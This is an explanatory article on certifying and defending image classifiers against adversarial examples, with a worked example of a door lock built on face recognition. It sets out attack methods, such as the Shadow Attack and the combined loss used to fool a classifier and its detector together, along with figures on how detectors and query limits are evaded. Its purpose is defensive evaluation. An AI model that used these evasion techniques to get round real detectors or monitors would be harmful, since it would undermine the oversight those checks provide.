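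Bound propagation can fail to certify a robust input, as in a network with two inputs, 0.6 and 0.4. With a budget of 0.1, the first input lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the first layer computes their sum, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and their difference, which lies between 0 and 0.4. The gap between the two classes is the sum minus the difference minus 0.5. Bound propagation combines the lowest sum with the highest difference and gets −0.1, so it issues no certificate. But the sum minus the difference is twice the second input, so the gap is always at least 0.1.

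Such errors build up from layer to layer. Defenders keep them small by training the network for tight bounds, which makes it considerably less accurate. Cohen and colleagues quote an earlier finding that many weights in one family of certified networks became exactly zero. In *Position*, a paper on what certificates do for security, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add that bound propagation needs much more memory than smoothing, which limits the size of the network.

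RobustBench lists a five-layer CIFAR-10 network from 2020 with 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.24% provable accuracy at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so only 40 of the 10,000 pictures were neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. This makes the robustness figure unusually trustworthy, but the network is inaccurate. Bartoldson's network labels far more pictures correctly under AutoAttack than this one does without any attack.

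### Networks with a Lipschitz limit

A function has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than K times that distance. If the gap between "cat" and every other class has a Lipschitz constant of at most K in the ℓ2 norm, no perturbation smaller than the smallest gap divided by K can change the label. Smoothing gives the same kind of guarantee, because Φ⁻¹ of the probability of "cat" has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

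It is hard to find a small enough K. Khan and colleagues note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound, but it is often too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can double a distance, this method gives K = 1,024, and a gap of 0.5 certifies a radius of only about 0.0005.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building the network from operations that never increase distances. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. Other steps shift numbers to neighbouring positions in the picture or replace some of them with their absolute values. The layers' constants then multiply to 1, and a single run of the network gives both the label and a certificate, with no random noise and no failure probability.

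Their largest CIFAR-10 network has 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. BRO, the best 2025 method in their comparison, reached 78.3% at the smallest radius with a smaller network. Synthetic images helped, as they do in adversarial training, and raised the certified accuracy of a network with 256 million weights from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255.

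These radii are much smaller than they may appear beside the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 doesn't cover changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by one level out of 255. Covering every ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 would take a radius about twelve times as large.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy pictures. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead puts an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier. The diffusion model removes the noise from each copy in a single step, and the classifier labels the result. A stronger attack can lower the robustness figures for diffusion purifiers, but it cannot lower the certified figure.

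| Classifier | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022 | 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022 | 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 0.14 (36/255) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

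At a radius of 1.0, the older smoothing results are well above the newest Lipschitz result. The comparison is uneven because Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used models that had learned from additional data, whereas Hu and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone. Smoothing also needs thousands of runs per certificate. It has the better record on large pictures for a defender who can do that many runs and accepts a small chance of error.

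Lipschitz networks may still improve with size. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making the network four times as wide. Doubling its depth from 64 to 128 layers had almost no effect.

### A valid certificate for a wrong answer

A certificate shows that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. A classifier that returns "cat" for every input has a certificate of unlimited radius on every CIFAR-10 picture and an accuracy of 10%. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and that even a picture somebody has already tampered with can have a certificate.

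Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built an attack to produce such pictures. Their Shadow Attack sets no limit on the norm of the perturbation. For a wrong class t, it looks for the δ that minimises

L(x + δ, t) + λ₁ · C(δ) + λ₂ · TV(δ) + λ₃ · D(δ)

The three penalties discourage large overall changes in colour, abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The resulting change tends to look like a smooth shift in brightness. For attacks on smoothing, L is the loss averaged over 400 noisy copies of the image, so the attack searches for an image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label.

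The less restricted version of the attack found a certified wrong answer for every original picture on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for attacked pictures and 0.47 for untouched ones, so a defender who took a large radius as a sign of safety would have trusted the attacked pictures more. On ImageNet, the averages were nearly equal at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 0.5 they were 0.38 for attacked pictures and 0.61 for untouched ones. A small radius might therefore give some warning of an attack there, but Cullen and colleagues point out that no theory supports relying on it.

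The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP, the bound-propagation method behind the RobustBench entry. At 8/255, the larger networks correctly labelled and certified 28.8% of untouched pictures on average, and certified a wrong label for 32.7% of attacked ones.

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled!*, concentrated the change in chosen regions of the picture. They report invisible perturbations on ImageNet that give the wrong class a larger certified radius than the correct class had. Their attack succeeded against DensePure, which combines smoothing with a diffusion model, so the weakness extends beyond the early certified classifiers.

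None of these results makes a certificate false. Suppose a system labels a picture "truck" with a certified radius of 0.65, and an attacker may have altered the picture beforehand. If the attacker cannot make changes larger than that radius, the original would also have been labeled "truck", so the attack achieved nothing. If larger changes are possible, the certificate does not guarantee that the original would have received the same label. Certified accuracy also remains valid, because it counts correctly labeled, unaltered test pictures and covers only perturbations within the given radius around them.

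### Reading a certificate

Suppose a supplier advertises the ImageNet classifier with 82.8% clean and 71.1% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. About 14% of the pictures it labels correctly lack a certificate of that size, so an interceptor who stays within the radius can succeed on at most that share, whatever attack he uses. If he can try ten of these pictures, chosen at random, his chance of succeeding on at least one is at most 78%. Testing the classifier with a particular attack gives only a lower limit on how often an interceptor could succeed.

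The certified radius has to match what the attacker can do. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture, changes each value by about a third of one pixel level. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 doesn't cover changing even one value by 9 levels. Rotating or shifting the picture usually exceeds either limit.

In the imaginary door lock example, if the attacker's glasses frames cover 5% of the picture and he changes every value there by half its range, the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of about 43. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 gives no guarantee against a perturbation that large.

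A buyer also has to check that the guarantee applies to the system in use. With smoothing, it applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the network alone. With a Lipschitz network, the limit has to hold for every input. Khan and colleagues encourage a limit during training by sampling noise around the training pictures and penalising violations, so they describe their networks' robustness as empirical, not certified. Their theorem would give a radius if the limit held.

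Even when a proof is correct, mistakes in the program that implements it can make its certificates wrong. Tobler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found that a published certifier for Lipschitz networks approved any input whose scores were all equal. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, so its certified radius should be zero. Using the weights, they could search for inputs whose scores were all zero, and the program certified these at any radius. They responded by writing a certifier whose code comes with a machine-checked proof.

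Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can also help an attacker, by showing how far he has to move a picture before its label can change. They recommend giving certificates only to trusted users, but this restriction makes little difference against a white-box attacker, who can compute the certificates himself.

A certificate is most useful when something outside the classifier keeps the attacker within the certified limit. The limit doesn't have to be a norm. Cullen and colleagues mention certificates that cover a limited number of edits to a sequence. The malware scanner that only adds points for suspicious features also has a proof, which covers attackers who only add material to a file, since additions can't lower its score.

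## Adding a detector, a secret or a human check

If nothing in the situation stops the attacker from exceeding the perturbation limit assumed by a certificate or a robust accuracy figure, the defender has to add a safeguard. Miller and colleagues recommend a detector, because it can detect a large perturbation even when no person is checking the inputs.

### Why a larger perturbation may not pay

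When a classifier has a detector, an attack must change the label without causing an alarm. A larger perturbation is more likely to change the label but also more likely to cause an alarm, so the attacker can do best at a middle strength. Suppose that changing the label and escaping the detector are independent. A small perturbation that changes the label in 20% of cases and escapes in 90% succeeds 18% of the time. A medium one that changes the label in 60% of cases and escapes in 50% succeeds 30% of the time. A large one that always changes the label but escapes in only 5% of cases succeeds 5% of the time.

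Miller and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a detector called ADA. It models the network's internal values for untouched pictures of each class and raises an alarm when an input's values are too unusual. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack at a range of strengths. The share of attacks that changed the label without raising an alarm peaked at about 13% when the attacker knew only the classifier and about 25% when the attacker also knew ADA. Crafting an attack on the classifier took 0.72 seconds on average, while ADA checked a picture in 0.00114 seconds, about 630 times faster.

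They concede that ADA doesn't defeat the white-box attacker and claim only that it makes him work harder. The extra work is small for an attacker who needs only one picture. If each attack takes 0.72 seconds and one in four escapes detection, he needs about three seconds of computing. Attacks designed to evade the detector as well take longer, but even if each took 100 times as long, he would need only about five minutes.

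The 25% peak also understates the attacker's chances, because it is the best result for a single strength applied to every picture. He can try each picture at many strengths and keep whatever works. He can also try many pictures, and at a 25% success rate he has a 94% chance of finding at least one that works among ten random pictures.

Because the attacker has a copy of the detector, he can test pictures on his own computer and send only one that he knows will pass. The real detector never receives his failed attempts, so the defender never gets the alarm that was a large part of the case for detection over robust classification.

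### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and bypassed all of them. Their basic method treats the alarm as one more class. If F_j(x) is the classifier's score for class j, and D(x) is a detector output that is positive for suspicious pictures, the alarm gets the score

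F_alarm(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max_j F_j(x)

Suppose a perturbed cat picture scores 3 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for frog. If D is 0.5, the alarm scores 4.5 and wins. If the attacker adjusts the picture until D is −0.2, the alarm scores 2.4 and "dog" wins. So an ordinary targeted attack towards "dog" on this enlarged classifier fools the classifier and the detector at once.

The table shows three of the ten detectors. The last column gives the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation without and with the detector.

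| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it fully | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network trained on attacked pictures, MNIST | Detector catches 98% | Succeeds every time | 2.05, then 2.31 |
| Network that reads the classifier's internal values, CIFAR-10 | Detector catches 81%, with 28% false alarms | Defeats it completely | 0.169, then 0.227 |
| Comparison with the internal values of training pictures, MNIST | Detector works | Evades it | 2.05, then 3.81 |

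The last of these resembles ADA most closely. On MNIST, the attacker had to nearly double the perturbation to evade it, and people could begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against an attacker unaware of it, because it scored 80% of the attacked pictures as more typical than the originals. Miller and colleagues report that ADA detects ordinary Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 better than any of the ten detectors.

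Some detectors recognise a side effect of one attack on one dataset. Handwritten digits in MNIST have a border that is almost always black, and common attacks brighten it slightly. One detector relied on this difference without its designers knowing, and it found no such difference on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knows about the border can leave it unchanged. Miller and colleagues describe an even simpler detector for an early attack that adds white dots to digits. It counts the separate white regions in the image. This works very well against that attack, but an attacker who knows the rule can avoid making isolated dots.

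As with a classifier, a failed attack on a detector doesn't prove that the detector is robust. One of the ten detectors runs the network 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and flags the input if the answers vary too much. It caught 95% of ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner first applied the enlarged-classifier method to it, the detector still caught 60% of their attacks. They found that the detector's use of probabilities instead of raw scores had disrupted the search, and they then defeated the detector by using a different loss.

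Recent papers usually include the detector in the attack. In *USAD* (2026), the attacker has full access to both parts and runs PGD on

L(f(x + δ), y) − S(x + δ)

where S is the detector's measure of suspicion, so a picture that looks suspicious lowers the total. *GraphRectify* (2026) also uses attacks that aim at both parts. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a detector may look effective against fixed attacks and fail once the attacker includes its score, and recommends attacking each detector directly.

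A detection rate depends on whether the attacks were aimed at the detector. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), which concerns classifiers for particle-physics data, attacks fooled the undefended classifier about 70% of the time. Adding a detector cut this to between 5% and 8%, which was better than adversarial training achieved. But those attacks came from other training runs and were not aimed at the detector. The first detector Carlini and Wagner tested caught 98% of such attacks but none of those tailored to it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which reviews this history, concludes that no current defence combines scalability, proof and practical robustness well enough for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

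### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone who has a classifier with a detector that is robust at distance ε can build from it a classifier without a detector that is robust at ε/2. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems, even though the defender only has to notice tampering and doesn't have to recover the right label.

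In this proof, the original system is robust on a picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The new classifier handles a possibly altered picture x′ in two steps:

1. Run the original system on x′. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and return that picture's label.

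Suppose the attacker has moved x to x′, a distance of at most ε/2. The search in step 2 must find a point that the original system accepts, because x is one and lies within ε/2 of x′. Any such point the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the original system never returns a wrong label within that distance, so the new classifier labels x′ correctly.

For example, suppose a picture has a single pixel with value x = 100, and ε is 8. The original system then either classifies the picture correctly or rejects it at every value from 92 to 108. If an attacker moves the value to 104 and the system rejects it, the search covers 100 to 108, which includes the original value and stays within the safe range.

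The new classifier is impractical because searching every picture within ε/2 would take far too long for a deep network. Tramèr argues that the result is still a useful check on claims about detectors. The classifier needs no additional training data, and data seems to limit robust classification more than computing time does. Nobody knows how to get much better robustness from unlimited time when classifying. A claim about a detector is therefore doubtful if it implies an implausibly robust classifier.

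Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For example, the claimed results of a 2019 detector from Miller's group amounted to a robust accuracy of at least 75% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Either the detector was an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or stronger attacks would evade it. Tramèr thinks evasion is more likely, since most of the 14 detectors had faced only fixed attacks.

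A buyer can run the same check by subtracting the classifier's ordinary error rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of attacks missed from 100%. One of the 14 detectors had rates of 5%, 20% and 19% at an ℓ2 distance of 4, which gives 56%. The best classifier at a distance of 2 had only 10%. If a supplier today claims detection at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the buyer can compare the result with the 73.71% of Bartoldson's network at 8/255, and a much higher figure would need very strong evidence.

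Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of a picture that the classifier labels differently. If the 73.71% figure is accurate, Bartoldson's network would give a detector with the same robust accuracy at 16/255, double the classifier's distance. But the detector would reject or mislabel about 26% of untouched pictures.

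This makes it hard to argue that detection helps against a white-box attacker if robust classification gives no protection. If no classifier could resist the attacker at ε/2, however long it computed, then no detector could resist the attacker at ε. The proof applies only to distance measures that obey the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover stickers measured by their area. It also counts a false alarm as an error, although in some systems a false alarm does far less harm than a wrong label.

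Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detection with correction in a different setting. The defender publishes a model f but keeps some information private, such as training examples. The attacker may send any input. A detection defence raises an alarm whenever f is wrong, while a mitigation defence can compute a new answer and raises an alarm only if it can't get that answer right.

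For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser show that a defence by mitigation exists whenever a defence by detection does, and vice versa. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender runs the mitigation and raises an alarm if the resulting label differs from the one f gives. Each input has only one correct label, so if the two labels differ, at least one is wrong. Unlike Tramèr's search, this takes little extra computing. It doesn't carry over to tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing text, because two good models will often disagree without either being wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct such a task in which, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a defender can correct the answers but cannot detect the attacks.

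### False alarms and rejected inputs

Most inputs to most systems are honest, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 75% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 75 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 168 hours to check them. A stricter alarm threshold reduces this work but lets more attacks through. Miller and colleagues criticise the demand that detectors stop white-box attackers partly because it leaves out this trade-off. However, Carlini and Wagner do report false alarms in their tests, where one detector wrongly flagged 92% of untouched MNIST digits and 98% of untouched CIFAR-10 pictures.

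The value of rejecting an input depends on what the system does next, as with abstention in randomised smoothing. Miller and colleagues call a "don't know" answer essential for systems that check identity, which can then deny access.

A white-box attacker knows the detector's threshold and can craft inputs that score just below it. He can also trigger false alarms with harmless inputs until the staff stop checking carefully or relax the threshold.

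### Secret detectors and random choices

There is a stronger case for keeping a detector secret than a classifier, because an attacker may be unable to query the detector. Miller and colleagues therefore advise against answering "don't know" when the attacker can see the answer, since each rejection would reveal something about the detector. This conflicts with their advice to reject suspicious inputs at an identity check, where the attacker can always see whether he was let in.

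They also write that nobody has shown that attacks on a substitute detector transfer well to the real one. Carlini and Wagner had tested this two years earlier. They trained two copies of the detector that reads the classifier's internal values, each on half of the data, and tested whether attacks on one copy fooled the other. On MNIST, the attacks succeeded 84% of the time, and 98% of the time when the perturbations were 28% larger. Against the detector that compares an input with training pictures, an attacker with a separate 5% of the data did as well as one with full knowledge.

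In these tests the attacker knew the type of detector and how the defender had trained it. An attacker who doesn't know the type has a harder task, and the fall from a peak of 25% to 13% for ADA gives some idea of how much harder. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that process images and text together, relies on a smaller secret. In one of its tests, the attacker knows the method and the score but not the reference pictures it compares inputs with. Carlini and Wagner's result with 5% of the data suggests that such a secret may not help much if the attacker can collect similar pictures.

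Secrecy is realistic only on a server, because a detector inside a phone or a lock is as easy to extract as the classifier next to it. A white-box attacker knows the detector, so secrecy protects the system only by preventing attackers from gaining white-box access.

Choosing a defence at random can work even when the attacker knows every component. Miller and colleagues suggest installing several different defences and picking one at random for each input, so that not even an insider knows which one he will face. If there are three detectors and the attacker's picture evades only one, each attempt has a one in three chance of success, and five attempts give him an 87% chance of at least one success. The defender must therefore also limit attempts or impose a serious penalty for failure.

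A white-box attacker can also look for a picture that evades all three detectors, by adding their scores to his loss or averaging over the random choice. This is harder than evading one, but such a picture, if one exists, works whichever detector is chosen. The defender also has to make the choice unpredictable. Miller and colleagues mention the processor's clock as a source of randomness, but an attacker who controls when his picture arrives might be able to predict the choice.

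### Limits on queries

A system can limit how many inputs each user sends, or watch for series of inputs that look like a search. Miller and colleagues used ADA to detect the queries that an attacker sends to train a substitute for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When ADA was applied to batches of queries, it separated them from honest inputs very reliably in the later rounds. Systems that keep a history of queries can detect a search because it sends many similar pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a test in which one search method succeeded 55% of the time against Blacklight, an earlier system of this kind, and never against the paper's new system.

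An attack called OARS, designed to evade such systems, got past the new one, but only by adding a lot of noise. According to the paper, this much noise "defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack". That is true only if someone sees the picture or something else limits the noise, an assumption that also weakens many claims for robust classifiers.

None of these limits hinder a white-box attacker who works offline. He sends no queries during his search, so the one picture he submits has no suspicious history. Limits on attempts still matter when he can't reproduce the real conditions offline, as with a physical disguise in unfamiliar light, or when the defence makes a random choice.

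### Human review

Human reviewers can stop an attack only if they see the input in time. If they see only the inputs that a detector flags, an attacker who evades the detector also evades them. Checking a random sample as well helps a little. If reviewers check 1% of inputs at random, they have a 1% chance of seeing a single attack and a 63% chance of seeing at least one of 100 attacks. Random review is therefore more useful against repeated abuse than against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

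Having a person check every input before the system acts on it removes this weakness, but then the classifier saves little labour. Such checks may be worthwhile for a few important decisions, such as large payments or entry to a building at night. A later review can't undo an entry, but it can help the owner catch the intruder or repair the classifier.

A white-box attacker controls the picture that a human reviewer sees. If the reviewer would notice a strange pattern, the attacker can use a fainter perturbation. If robust training stops faint perturbations from working, he may be able to use one that misleads people as well. Reviewers do better with information he can't alter, such as a second photograph from another camera or the sender's history.

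### A check that doesn't depend on the input

Changing a picture doesn't help an attacker get past a check that requires a password, a badge or a code sent to a phone. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for this additional proof of identity only after a detector has raised an alarm, to avoid inconveniencing everybody every time. But a white-box attacker can avoid the alarm, so he faces the second check only if the system always requires it.

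The second check also has to be independent of the classifier. A second face recogniser is a poor choice because a perturbation that fools one network often fools another, and an attacker with both sets of weights can attack them together. For voice commands to Apple's Siri, Miller and colleagues suggest that speaker recognition could block an altered recording. They acknowledge that voice cloning can defeat speaker recognition, but say limited privileges and two-factor authentication would still keep an intruder out of a private website.

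A password can be kept secret in a way that a classifier's weights cannot, because each customer can have a different one and replacing it takes a minute. The white-box attacker can still steal a password, watch somebody type it or trick somebody into revealing it, but knowing the weights doesn't make any of these easier. They are ordinary security problems with well-known remedies.

### Choosing for the door lock

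The owner of the imaginary office lock wants at most one stranger in 100 to get in. The stranger has patterned glasses frames, his own copy of the lock and five unobserved attempts a night. The safest assumption is that he always finds a pattern that makes the lock label him as an employee. The table compares several additions to the lock, using ADA's 13% on CIFAR-10 as a rough guide to a secret detector's performance.

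| Addition | What the stranger can do | Chance of entry in one night |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wear the frames | 100% |
| Detector inside the lock | Test the frames on his own copy | Up to 100% |
| Secret detector on a server | Try five different patterns | 50% |
| The same, with the door locked after one alarm | Try one pattern | 13% |
| Four-digit code, any employee's accepted | Guess five times | About 1% |
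| Four-digit code of the employee the camera recognises | Guess five times | 0.05% |

No detector in the table comes near the owner's 1% limit. A code does, but how much it helps depends on which codes the lock accepts. If the lock accepts any of the 20 employees' codes, each guess has a 20 in 10,000 chance of working, and five guesses reach the limit. If it accepts only the code of the employee whose label the classifier returned, each guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The stranger would then need 20 nights to reach the limit, so the lock should block further attempts and alert the owner well before that.

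These figures assume random codes. If people chose their own, many would pick a birthday or 1234. The owner should also keep the codes out of the unit on the outside wall, because someone who stole it and extracted even a scrambled list could test all 10,000 possible codes in moments. The stranger's own copy of the lock doesn't help him find a code, because it contains the same weights but none of this office's codes.

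A remote guard who compares each face with the employee's photograph before the door opens would be another good choice if few people enter at night. The frames cover only a small part of the face, so the guard can judge the rest. A secret detector could still be useful to alert the owner. If 20 employees each enter four times a day and the false-alarm rate is 1%, it would raise about four false alarms in a five-day week.

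The classifier's robustness still matters after the owner adds the code. An attacker who has watched an employee type the code must now make the classifier output that employee's label, because none of the other 19 will work. This turns an untargeted attack into a targeted one, which usually needs a larger perturbation. The owner should therefore test the classifier by running a targeted attack for each employee, using only patterns that fit on the frames.
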